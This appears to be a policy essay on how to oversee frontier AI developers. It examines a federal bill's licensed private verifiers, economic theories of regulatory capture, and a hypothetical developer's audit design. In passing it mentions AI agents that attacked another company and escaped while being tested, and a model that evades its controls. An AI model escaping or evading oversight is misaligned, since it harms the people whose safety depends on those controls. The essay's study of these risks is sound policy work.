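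Balancing benefits against risks leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. Its expected cost is $5 billion, so on a simple reading it would pass with expected benefits of $6 billion. Two honest IVOs could disagree about both figures by a factor of ten, and the developer would supply much of the evidence for the benefits. It would be much harder to show that an IVO had been too generous than it was to show that auditors in Gujarat had reported false readings.

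The IVO's right of access is stronger than the compliance auditor's. It covers unredacted records, staff and systems, and extends to models the company uses only internally. The developer's security rules must be narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report. METR has comparable access at Anthropic today, but only because Anthropic permits it.

An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of the plan. By day 30, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary that opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If an IVO later found that an earlier conclusion no longer held, for example because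 a model had gained new abilities, it would have to report this within a week.

Simultaneous delivery would make it harder for an IVO to drop a finding when the client objects, as Andersen did with Enron, because the IVO could not quietly withdraw a finding once it had sent the report. But the bill does not stop the IVO from discussing a draft with the developer first, so the two could bargain over findings before the report is sent.

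The clause on revoking licences is the bill's best answer to that. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it verified were not adequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives an IVO a business reason to put bad news in its report even if the client objects. It might also lead an IVO to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

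### From a warning to an order

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Unless an order stated otherwise, it would also cover any model made by modifying the restricted one.

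A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order had replaced it. The federal district court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Under these rules, delay would cost the developer money, whereas it worked in Meta's favour when Schrems complained about its data transfers.

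The bill has no comparable procedure for a Secretary who does too little. The Secretary would not have to answer an IVO's referral or explain a decision not to act, and outsiders would have no right to demand a response or an explanation. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the bill does not require anyone to tell it about referrals that did not lead to an order. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the referrals, so someone outside the Commerce Department would probably know about them.

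The bill gives its overseers little independence. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, would appoint the Under Secretary, with no Senate vote, no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. If a president wanted to favour a developer, these two officials in the same department could license undemanding IVOs and ignore the IVOs' warnings. The inspectors general had more formal protection than this and were still removed from office.

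The bill is weakest on dangers that are serious but not yet imminent. A developer would have to respond to an IVO's recommendations, but no clause expressly requires it to carry them out. The Under Secretary's rules on IVOs must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might support such a duty. But the phrase comes from a list about licensing, so a court might not read it that broadly. A developer could therefore receive a report that its precautions were inadequate, publish a redacted copy and continue as before. The British government was in much the same position after the ombudsman's report on state pensions. Fathom, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress to give the government ways to make companies fix such inadequacies early.

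### Immunity, secrecy and staff

An IVO would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence of the misconduct. People who lost only property could not sue the IVO, even if it had lied. The bill bans knowing misrepresentation by IVOs but sets a fine only for developers. An IVO that lied would risk losing its licence, and possibly prosecution under the general law against false statements to the government.

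Damages from a disaster could exceed everything an IVO owned, so without a limit on liability, competent organisations might refuse the work or charge enormous fees. That is a reasonable argument for capping damages, but not for protecting deliberate deception. Investors, by contrast, can sue an accounting firm that was merely careless.

The bill also exempts IVO reports and supporting material held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. The developer would have to publish its own copy, but it would choose what to black out, and only federal and state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review those choices. A journalist who suspected that a developer had hidden a damaging finding could not use the usual route of requesting the document and going to court if the government refuses. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) leaves out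 both this exemption and the IVOs' immunity.

The bill does not protect whistleblowers. The June draft would have banned retaliation against them, as DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains, but the sponsors left that section out. Any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but an employee whom the developer identified and fired would have no remedy under the bill. The Under Secretary would have to review incident reports from developers but could ignore those from anyone else.

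This weakens the IVOs too. They could question staff, but an engineer with no protection against dismissal has good reason to say little. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives had similar worries about speaking up.

### What would happen to the state laws

In exchange for federal oversight, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Developers have wanted something like this, and in June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single set of federal rules would spare companies conflicting or duplicate requirements, but it would also let them focus their lobbying on one set of rules.

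The June draft would have overridden state laws on model development more broadly than the July bill would, and King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft. Nat Purser, who works for the auditing nonprofit AVERI, welcomed the July bill's narrower scope in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the June draft's ban would have ended after three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while the July bill's ban has no end date.

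King writes that the bill would override new state laws, but the summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets, so it is unclear whether the word "new" would spare existing laws. If the summary is right, there might be up to a year when nobody could enforce a framework against developers. The ban on state rules would take effect when the president signed the bill, but developers would have up to a year to publish a framework under federal law and hire their first compliance auditor.

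States would keep their general laws, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they are not in any of the three areas. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal act, which would add the many separate overseers Madison favoured. But they could not sue over a violation while the federal attorney general was suing over it, and a federal case would pause an earlier state case. The FRONTIER Act does not require the federal government to pursue its case diligently, which is the condition in the Clean Water Act that defeated Laidlaw's friendly lawsuit.

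### Whether a developer should choose its own verifier

The idea of licensed private verifiers is a few years old. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Government would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to meet those goals. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued for a similar system and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

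Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than developers do, and that detailed rules would be out of date within months. Specialist bodies could update their methods without waiting for Congress. King expects the bill to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance industry veterans and experts from AI safety institutes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could have more varied expertise and fewer conflicts of interest than a developer's internal reviewers.

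Clark works for a company that IVOs would examine, and Ball has since joined another, OpenAI. That does not make their argument wrong, and their point about expertise is strong because Congress could not have written sensible tests in 2023 for the models of 2026.

The main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, so an IVO could lose business by being strict. An essay in AI Frontiers, also posted on the website of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, makes this objection and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. But Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", King reports.

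The table sets out how far the bill answers the objection.

| Danger | Safeguard in the bill | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks a lenient IVO | Every IVO needs a licence and must show independence from the industry | The developer can choose the most lenient licence holder |
| The IVO softens its findings to keep a client | It can lose its licence if it misses a failure | Somebody has to discover the failure |
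| The developer drops a strict IVO | None | The bill sets no minimum term and requires no explanation |
| The fee depends on the result | An express ban, but only for compliance audits | The Under Secretary would write the rule for IVOs |
| The developer withholds records | A legal right of access, with fines for refusal | The IVO has to know what to ask for |
| Nobody checks the IVO's work | The Under Secretary can order a repeat assessment at any time | No repeat is compulsory or random |

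So the bill deals fairly well with access and with what happens to a report after the IVO writes it. But it lets the developer choose and pay the IVO, two powers that the Gujarat trial took away from factories.

King answers that competition rewards good work, because no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But customers want speed and low prices, while the public needs an IVO to be strict. In Gujarat, price competition had produced cheap audits that were mostly worthless. The threat of losing a licence would push IVOs to be strict. How strongly would depend on how often the Under Secretary ordered repeat assessments, and on whether these could reliably show that the first IVO was wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that measure what assessors want them to.

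Only a handful of companies would count as very large developers, so IVOs would also lack the many clients that, in DeAngelo's theory, keep a large audit firm honest. An IVO with two clients could lose half its income by offending one. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which the Commerce Secretary does not control, report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there were and how independent they remained.

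## The mechanisms compared: track record and ease of capture

Economists have worked out when an overseer with a reason to please the company it watches will give in to it, and why the legislators who create overseers may not want strict ones.

### What industries want from government

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. His main example was a quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. That was about $25 a person, too little for most voters to study the policy, but the oil companies had a strong reason to defend it. They could offer political parties the votes and resources that parties need. If a legislator refused ten large industries, each would campaign for a more obliging successor.

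Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways had less to fear from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances. Stigler did a similar analysis of licences for barbers, lawyers and other occupations, but called the results "not robust". A commentary published by ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives the words "as a rule" as the main example.

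Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators or to the people who appoint them. He wrote that the only way to get a different regulator was to change its political support and to reward its members on a basis unrelated to what they did for the industry. The second condition resembles Madison's rule about pay.

### When a supervisor hides bad news

The French economist Jean Tirole modelled the overseer's own choice in 1986. A principal, such as a government, hires a supervisor to watch an agent, such as a company. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence against the agent, and can hide it but cannot invent it. The agent may offer something in return for silence. In a simplified version, with the risk of discovery added, the supervisor hides the evidence if

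k × G > R + p × L

Here G is what the agent gains from silence, and k is the share of G that it can turn into a benefit for the supervisor. R is the supervisor's reward for reporting honestly, p is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and L is what the supervisor loses if that happens.

Suppose a bad finding would cost a company $50 million, and nobody pays overseers extra for reporting one, so R is zero. The other figures in the table are also invented.

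| Overseer | Benefit from hiding (k × G) | Expected loss (p × L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with one large client | 30% of $50 million = $15 million in profit on future work | 10% of $40 million = $4 million | Hides |
| Auditor assigned by lot, with a fifth of its work rechecked | 5% of $50 million = $2.5 million, which the company has to pay covertly | 20% of $40 million = $8 million | Reports |
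| Salaried inspector who hopes for an industry job | 3% of $50 million = $1.5 million in extra pay | 10% of $2 million = $0.2 million | Hides |

The inspector is the cheapest of the three to win over, because one person's career is worth much less than an audit firm's business. Banning inspectors from the industry for two years might cut the value of an industry job to $0.9 million, which is still more than the $0.2 million an inspector would expect to lose by hiding a finding. If rechecks also caught half of hidden findings, that expected loss would rise to $1 million and the inspector would report. A reward of $1.4 million for the finding would work without the ban or the rechecks.

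The size of the stake matters as much as the overseer's position. If a finding would cost the company $1 billion, 5 per cent of that is $50 million, which is enough for the auditor assigned by lot to hide the finding too. In practice k would probably fall, because a payment of that size is hard to conceal. Even so, a safeguard that works for a textile plant may fail when a company has billions of dollars at stake in a release.

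Tirole's model describes overseers who hide what they find. It leaves out overseers who never learn of a problem, such as an FAA engineer who never heard about the redesign of MCAS, and those who share the industry's outlook and may sincerely think a finding trivial. The model also assumes that the principal wants the truth, which Stigler doubted.

### Telling capture from leniency

Every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one and can call the regulator captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, has "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should:

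- say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
- show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists comes closest to passing Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Senior staff acted deliberately, and the firm's results improved without better audits, although the PCAOB's rules stayed the same. The Irish regulator's handling of Meta does not pass on present evidence. Its draft decisions favoured Meta, and Ireland's tax revenue gave it a motive, but the test requires more than a motive, and nobody has shown that Meta caused the drafts to favour it. The 2025 fall in deficiencies among the Big Four does not pass either, because its causes are still unknown. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors and the British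 government's refusal to compensate women over their pensions did not involve capture, because in both cases the overseer stayed independent but lacked the power to compel compliance.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real capture. That is reasonable when someone is accusing an agency, but the requirement would be too strict for someone designing one, because a designer can close off a route to capture without proving that anybody has used it.

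Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. If so, evidence that a company has influenced its overseer is usually a reason to repair the arrangement rather than abolish it.

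### The cases side by side

The table includes ways of evading an overseer as well as ways of capturing it, because the party being overseen can often choose whichever is easier.

| Mechanism | Who appoints | Who pays | Source of information | Power to compel | Typical failure | Cheapest way to capture or evade | Best evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company auditors (US) | Client's audit committee | Client | Client's books and staff | Can refuse to sign | Signs despite doubts | Future fees | Exposed 11% of the frauds that outsiders or employees brought to light |
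| Audit inspectors (PCAOB) | SEC | Levy, mainly on listed companies | Auditors' working papers | Can punish audit firms | Firm learns the sample in advance | Jobs for inspectors | Inspected auditors gave more warnings about failing companies |
| Assigned auditors (Gujarat trial) | Researchers, by lot | Central pool | Own measurements | None | Regulator ignores mild violations | Covert payments | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% |
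| Delegated certification (Boeing) | Boeing, with FAA approval since the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing's own data | Can withhold approval | Doubts stay inside the company | Pressure from managers | Very safe flying, though the cause is unclear |
| Nuclear inspectors | IAEA | Member states | Declarations, samples, cameras, satellites | Can report a breach | Hidden sites, or no penalty after a breach | Refusing entry | Samples contradicted North Korea's account |
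| Ombudsman (PHSO) | Monarch, after a Commons vote | Parliament | Files and witnesses, by right | Evidence only | Government refuses a costly remedy | Saying no | One complaint led to cleared loans for about 4,000 people |
| Inspectors general (US) | President, with Senate consent | Congress | Department's records, by right | Evidence only | President dismisses them | Dismissal | About $26 in potential savings per dollar spent |
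| Data protection complaints (Ireland) | Irish government | Irish state | Complaints and company documents | Fines and orders | Delay | Appeals and new legal justifications | Other regulators raised Facebook's fine from at most €36 million to €210 million |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the board | Trust that Meta funded | What Meta discloses | Single posts only | Meta bypasses it on large changes | A narrow remit | Ruled against Meta in 14 of 20 cases in 2021 |
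| Whistleblowers | Nobody | Sometimes a share of recovered money | First-hand knowledge | None, though some can sue | Silence | Threats to jobs or equity | Exposed 41% of health care frauds, where rewards are common |
| Invited AI testers | Mostly the developer, by agreement | Donors, clients or taxpayers | What the developer opens to them | None | Too little time or access | Withdrawing access | OpenAI fixed two security flaws within one business day |

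Most of the easy ways to capture an overseer are legal, or were when someone used them. Without bribing anyone, a company may renew a contract, hire an inspector after any required waiting period, give its appeal board a narrow remit or end a tester's access. Laws against corruption therefore don't prevent most of these methods.

The evidence of success is very uneven, and only the Gujarat result comes from a randomised trial. Nothing in the last column shows that any of these mechanisms has stopped a company from doing something worth billions to it.

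The mechanisms differ most in where their facts come from. Nuclear inspectors and the auditors in Gujarat took samples themselves, and whistleblowers reported what they had seen. Most other overseers relied on what the watched party had written down or chose to show them, even where the law let them demand more.

### Independence against formal powers

Reformers sometimes claim that who appoints an overseer matters more than what the overseer can order. The evidence from Gujarat supports this. The assigned auditors there had no new powers, but their reports became much more accurate. Italian auditors chosen by lot also seem to have improved their municipalities' finances. The Irish regulator could impose enormous fines on companies, but its largest penalties against Meta came after regulators from other countries overruled it.

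Other cases suggest the opposite. The PHSO and the IAEA were independent, but governments ignored their findings. FAA engineers were publicly paid and could withhold a certificate, but they still missed the problems with MCAS because Boeing had the knowledge they needed. For the inspectors general, the appointment process mattered less than the president's power to dismiss them.

An overseer's independence mainly affects whether it reports what it finds, while its powers affect what it can find and what happens after it reports. In an invented case, an overseer has an 80 per cent chance of finding a hazard, an 80 per cent chance of reporting it honestly once found, and a 30 per cent chance that somebody acts on the report. Multiplied together, these give a 19 per cent chance of a remedy. Perfect honesty would raise that to 24 per cent, while raising the chance of action to 50 per cent would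 bring it to 32. With different starting figures, improving honesty would help more. Independence therefore does not always matter more than powers, though it probably does for audits, where a false report can make every later step useless.

### Detecting against acting

Another common claim is that overseers usually know about the problem and fail to do anything. The record is close to even. In nine failures, the overseer knew the main facts, or had credible warnings, and the conduct continued or went without a full remedy:

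- Andersen at Enron
- North Korea's plutonium
- Iran since 2025
- British state pensions
- the European Commission's refusal to release X's risk assessment
- Meta's data transfers
- Meta's rule changes of January 2025
- Allen Stanford's fraud
- lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

In eight others, the overseer did not know in time:

- Iraq's secret nuclear programme
- Iran's plant at Natanz
- the redesign of MCAS
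- the 787's batteries
- the missing door plug bolts
- KPMG's use of the inspection lists
- the false pollution readings in Gujarat
- most of OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents.

A different choice of cases could easily change which list is longer. MCAS would move to the first list if what Boeing's authorised representatives knew counted as FAA knowledge. The count also probably understates failures to detect problems, because such a failure becomes known only when somebody discovers the problem later.

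Failures to act and failures to detect have different causes. In five of the nine failures to act, the overseer could not order a remedy. In the other four, it had some power but did not use it, or used it late. In most of the failures to detect, the overseer relied on the watched party's own records or declarations. Stronger penalties would do little to prevent those failures unless they also made the party more truthful.

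### A check against other audit systems

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 American audit systems, covering products from children's toys to drugs, to draw lessons for audits of algorithms. In nine of the 13, the audited party selects and pays the auditor. Only two require auditors to rotate, and only four require some public disclosure of the results. All 13 give auditors some access to information the public cannot see.

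The survey supports the concern about who appoints the inspector. Car owners who can choose an inspector favour lenient ones and are less likely to return to a garage that failed their car. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may differ little from self-assessment if the company picks and pays the auditor and sets the audit's scope, and if little happens afterwards.

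But comparing the 13 systems cannot separate the effect of who selects the auditors from the effect of public employment. The auditors are private in all nine systems where the audited party chooses them, and public in all four where the regulator does. None of the systems has private auditors chosen by someone other than the audited party, as Gujarat did.

The survey also gives reasons to take detection seriously. Patients at 205 English hospitals rated them cleaner during inspection periods. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Even an honest, independent inspector can give the wrong answer. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They acknowledge that their evidence is selective,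 and that access may matter only when auditors are also independent.

### How developers influence the rules

Even an honest, well-informed overseer may have only a weak law to enforce. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Companies' ability to set the agenda came up in 15 interviews, their advocacy in 13, and their influence over academic research in ten. These are informed opinions about how capture could happen and do not establish that it has.

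*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI regulation is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture as an argument against a central regulator, and adds that professions threatened by AI, such as lawyers, could also influence the rules in their favour. The warning is fair, but it also applies to private verifiers.

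OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Its aim is clearer in Europe, where it told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. When Time magazine reported this in 2023, OpenAI said the officials had asked for its views. The final AI Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. OpenAI plainly tried to influence the law, but other companies and some governments wanted much the same change, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

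Far more money went into the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, while Anthropic's chief executive personally gave Public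 First $1 million.

The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, in one Democratic primary in the state. Bores lost, but to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, its biggest bet on a competitive race, and that candidate lost too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff he had no plans for a second $25 million gift and called the matter a distraction. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI's staff.

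By Carpenter and Moss's standard, it is easy to show the donors' intent and action, but not that they changed policy. People also disagree in good faith about whether one national rulebook would serve the public. Election results don't settle whether the donors influenced policy because, as Stigler pointed out, legislators have reason to fear an industry's money before anyone spends it. Spending $8 million against a legislator who wrote a safety law may discourage others from writing one, even if the industry gained nothing from that seat.

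Stigler predicted that industries would use regulation to keep out new rivals. Leading the Future's spending fits better with what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules that bind them. They give the example of federal banking agencies that exempted national banks from state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. Anthropic's critics accuse it of the kind Stigler described. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the company was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law it had supported, SB 53, exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer to the charge of shutting out start-ups, but it does not show that Anthropic had no influence over the duties the law imposes on large developers, including itself.

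Legal demands from companies can also make criticism harder. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups. NBC News reported that in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, including The Midas Project and Encode, which had both criticised OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting part of Musk's position, and that the company wanted to know who was funding such groups. Encode said it had no funding from Musk.

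A party to a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for outside support. OpenAI's demand for messages about state legislation goes well beyond that, and a small nonprofit has to spend far more to answer it than OpenAI spends to make it.

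## Applying the record to a frontier AI developer

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented frontier developer, has just trained its most capable model. For three months before release, it wants 2,000 of its engineers to use the model inside the company's own computer systems to write code and run experiments. That is risky, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped while OpenAI was testing them. Suppose also that a national law binds every developer of Larkfield's size, so that no domestic rival gains by being less careful.

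### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

A public agency should assign Larkfield's auditor by lot from a list of licensed firms. The best support comes from Gujarat, where auditors assigned by lot under a wider package of reforms filed far fewer false reports. Random assignment may work less well when auditors lack expertise, since the Italian reform helped most where they were expert. The agency should therefore license only firms that can find a flaw it has hidden in a test model. Perhaps four firms would pass, so Larkfield could try to win favour with all of them. A single three-year term would remove the auditor's hope of keeping the client, though each new auditor would spend months learning how the company works.

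The licence also needs strict rules on jobs and money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a membership body for evaluators. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic who considers the evaluators captured, but KPMG's recruitment from its own inspector is a good reason to close those gaps.

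Larkfield should pay a compulsory levy into a pooled fund, from which the agency pays every auditor. The levy that funds the PCAOB shows that this can work for a whole industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar body to accredit and fund AI evaluators. Many assessors are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, so they can easily become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate.

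A levy protects auditors from the companies, but the government can still cut their budget, as it did the PCAOB's. Legislators could reduce that risk by fixing the rate in law. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. If Larkfield earned that much every quarter, a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise about $68 million a year, enough to employ roughly 120 people at the median pay of Anthropic's engineers. Funding the auditors from general taxation would end their financial dependence on developers, but they would then depend on a budget vote every year.

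### What the auditor sees, and who hears first

The FRONTIER bill gives verifiers access to records "upon request". Under that wording, Larkfield might not break the access rule by keeping quiet about a bad test result that nobody had asked for. The FAA had the same difficulty with MCAS, since it did not know what to ask Boeing. Larkfield's auditor should therefore have standing access to the following records:

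- results of every test on every version of the model, including abandoned ones
- the internal list of incidents
- logs of how the company uses its computing power
- records of safety decisions and of who objected.

Larkfield could provide more sensitive material, such as training methods and the model's files, only on request and within one day. METR's team at Anthropic is the closest precedent for standing access. Auditors who spend three years among Larkfield's staff may come to think like them, as bank examiners did in New York. A second team based outside the company should therefore rerun a random fifth of the tests without notice.

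The auditor should send each finding to Larkfield and the agency at the same time, as the FRONTIER bill requires, so that Larkfield cannot talk the auditor out of it first, as Enron did with Andersen. A copy should also go to an investigative office that belongs to the legislature, so that a captured agency cannot suppress the finding. But auditors make mistakes, and a finding based on a misread log could reach the agency before Larkfield has explained the log. Larkfield should therefore have three days to file a reply, and the auditor should answer it in writing. Keeping the original finding, the reply and the answer would prevent the kind of doubt that surrounds the PCAOB's latest figures.

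### Outside demands and automatic consequences

Employees, contractors, outside testers, companies that build on Larkfield's models and registered nonprofits should all be able to demand an inquiry. The agency would have 30 days to publish a reasoned answer, and an independent tribunal could review a refusal. The Midas Project's experience supports requiring an answer, because California has never had to tell it what became of its complaint about OpenAI. The agency would probably receive many weak complaints, as the SEC has with its tips, so a demand should identify a rule or a specific hazard and offer some evidence. A demand should not by itself delay the model, or rivals would file demands to cause delays.

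A bad finding should have an automatic consequence. If the model fails a safety test, or Larkfield withholds a record, Larkfield would have 24 hours to move the model into a sealed test environment without internet access. The British pension case and Iran's uranium both show that a finding may achieve little when somebody still has to decide whether to act on it.

False alarms are the main argument against automatic rules. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would flag four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, so about 70 per cent of the halts would be mistakes. If a second team independently retested the flagged models, with the same error rates, 77 per cent of those that failed both tests would be dangerous. But the second test would clear one in five of the dangerous models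 that the first had caught. The first halt should therefore be short, with a repeat test within ten days, and the agency should be able to keep restrictions in place when the two results conflict.

### Who appoints and removes the overseers

In the United States, the agency that gives orders would probably have to be in the executive branch, where a president may be able to dismiss its leaders at will. The law can still limit the effect of a dismissal. The levy, the lottery and the automatic halt would continue under any leader, and the legislature's office would still receive the findings. The head of that office could serve one long term, like the head of the Government Accountability Office.

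The dismissal of the inspectors general in 2025 is the main reason for this division and for stating in law that an improper removal has no effect. A long term could also protect an incompetent head, so the legislature should be able to remove the head by a two-thirds vote. The agency should also have to publish its reasons whenever it drops an auditor before the auditor's term ends.

### Whether concealment would pay

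Suppose Larkfield's tests show that the model sometimes evades its controls, and fixing this would delay release by three months. Larkfield could hide the result and release on time. A penalty deters this only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is what Larkfield gains by hiding the result. Assume that the new model would raise Larkfield's revenue by 10 per cent, or $1.7 billion over three months, and that half of this remains after computing and other costs. G is then $850 million.

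The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives caps penalties at $1 million per violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for various penalties to deter Larkfield.

| Penalty | Cost to Larkfield | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | Cannot deter, even if detection is certain |
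| $1 million a day for three years | $1.1 billion | 78% |
| 3% of yearly turnover, the AI Act's maximum | $2 billion | 42% |
| A one-year delay to the next model of similar value | $3.4 billion | 25% |

A court could count several violations, such as one for each hidden record, but it could also impose less than the maximum penalty. The bill raises the maximum to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and makes wilful violations a crime. The higher maximum would not help while the result remained hidden, because the Secretary of Commerce would have no reason to issue an order.

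An agency can set a penalty measured in time without knowing what the model is worth, because if early release is worth more than expected, the developer also loses more from a delay. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the delay has to be at least four days for each day gained by concealment. But customers would also lose a year's improvements, and a less careful rival might take the lead.

Several overseers can raise the chance of detection. If the auditor has a 30 per cent chance of finding the hidden result, the second team 20 per cent and a whistleblower's report 25 per cent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 58 per cent. The turnover fine would then be enough to deter Larkfield. This assumes the three chances are independent. If a small group at Larkfield could fool all three in the same way, the combined chance might be close to 30 per cent, and of the four penalties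 only the one-year delay would deter the company.

The sum also leaves out the executives who decide, who may collect a bonus for releasing on time while shareholders bear the fine. Executives should therefore certify personally that the auditor has received every test result, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to certify accounts. Once Larkfield has hidden something, heavy penalties give it a reason to keep hiding it. A much smaller penalty for companies that confess before anyone finds out would help, provided it is still large enough to make concealing and then confessing unprofitable.

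### Insurance or a public inspectorate instead

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm that Larkfield's model caused, so it would risk its own money by being lenient with Larkfield. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) compares this to fire insurance. An insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood gains from the protection that fireproofing one house gives the others, while the homeowner does not. An insurer of several developers might likewise pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone. Trout (2024) proposed a related scheme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its risk.

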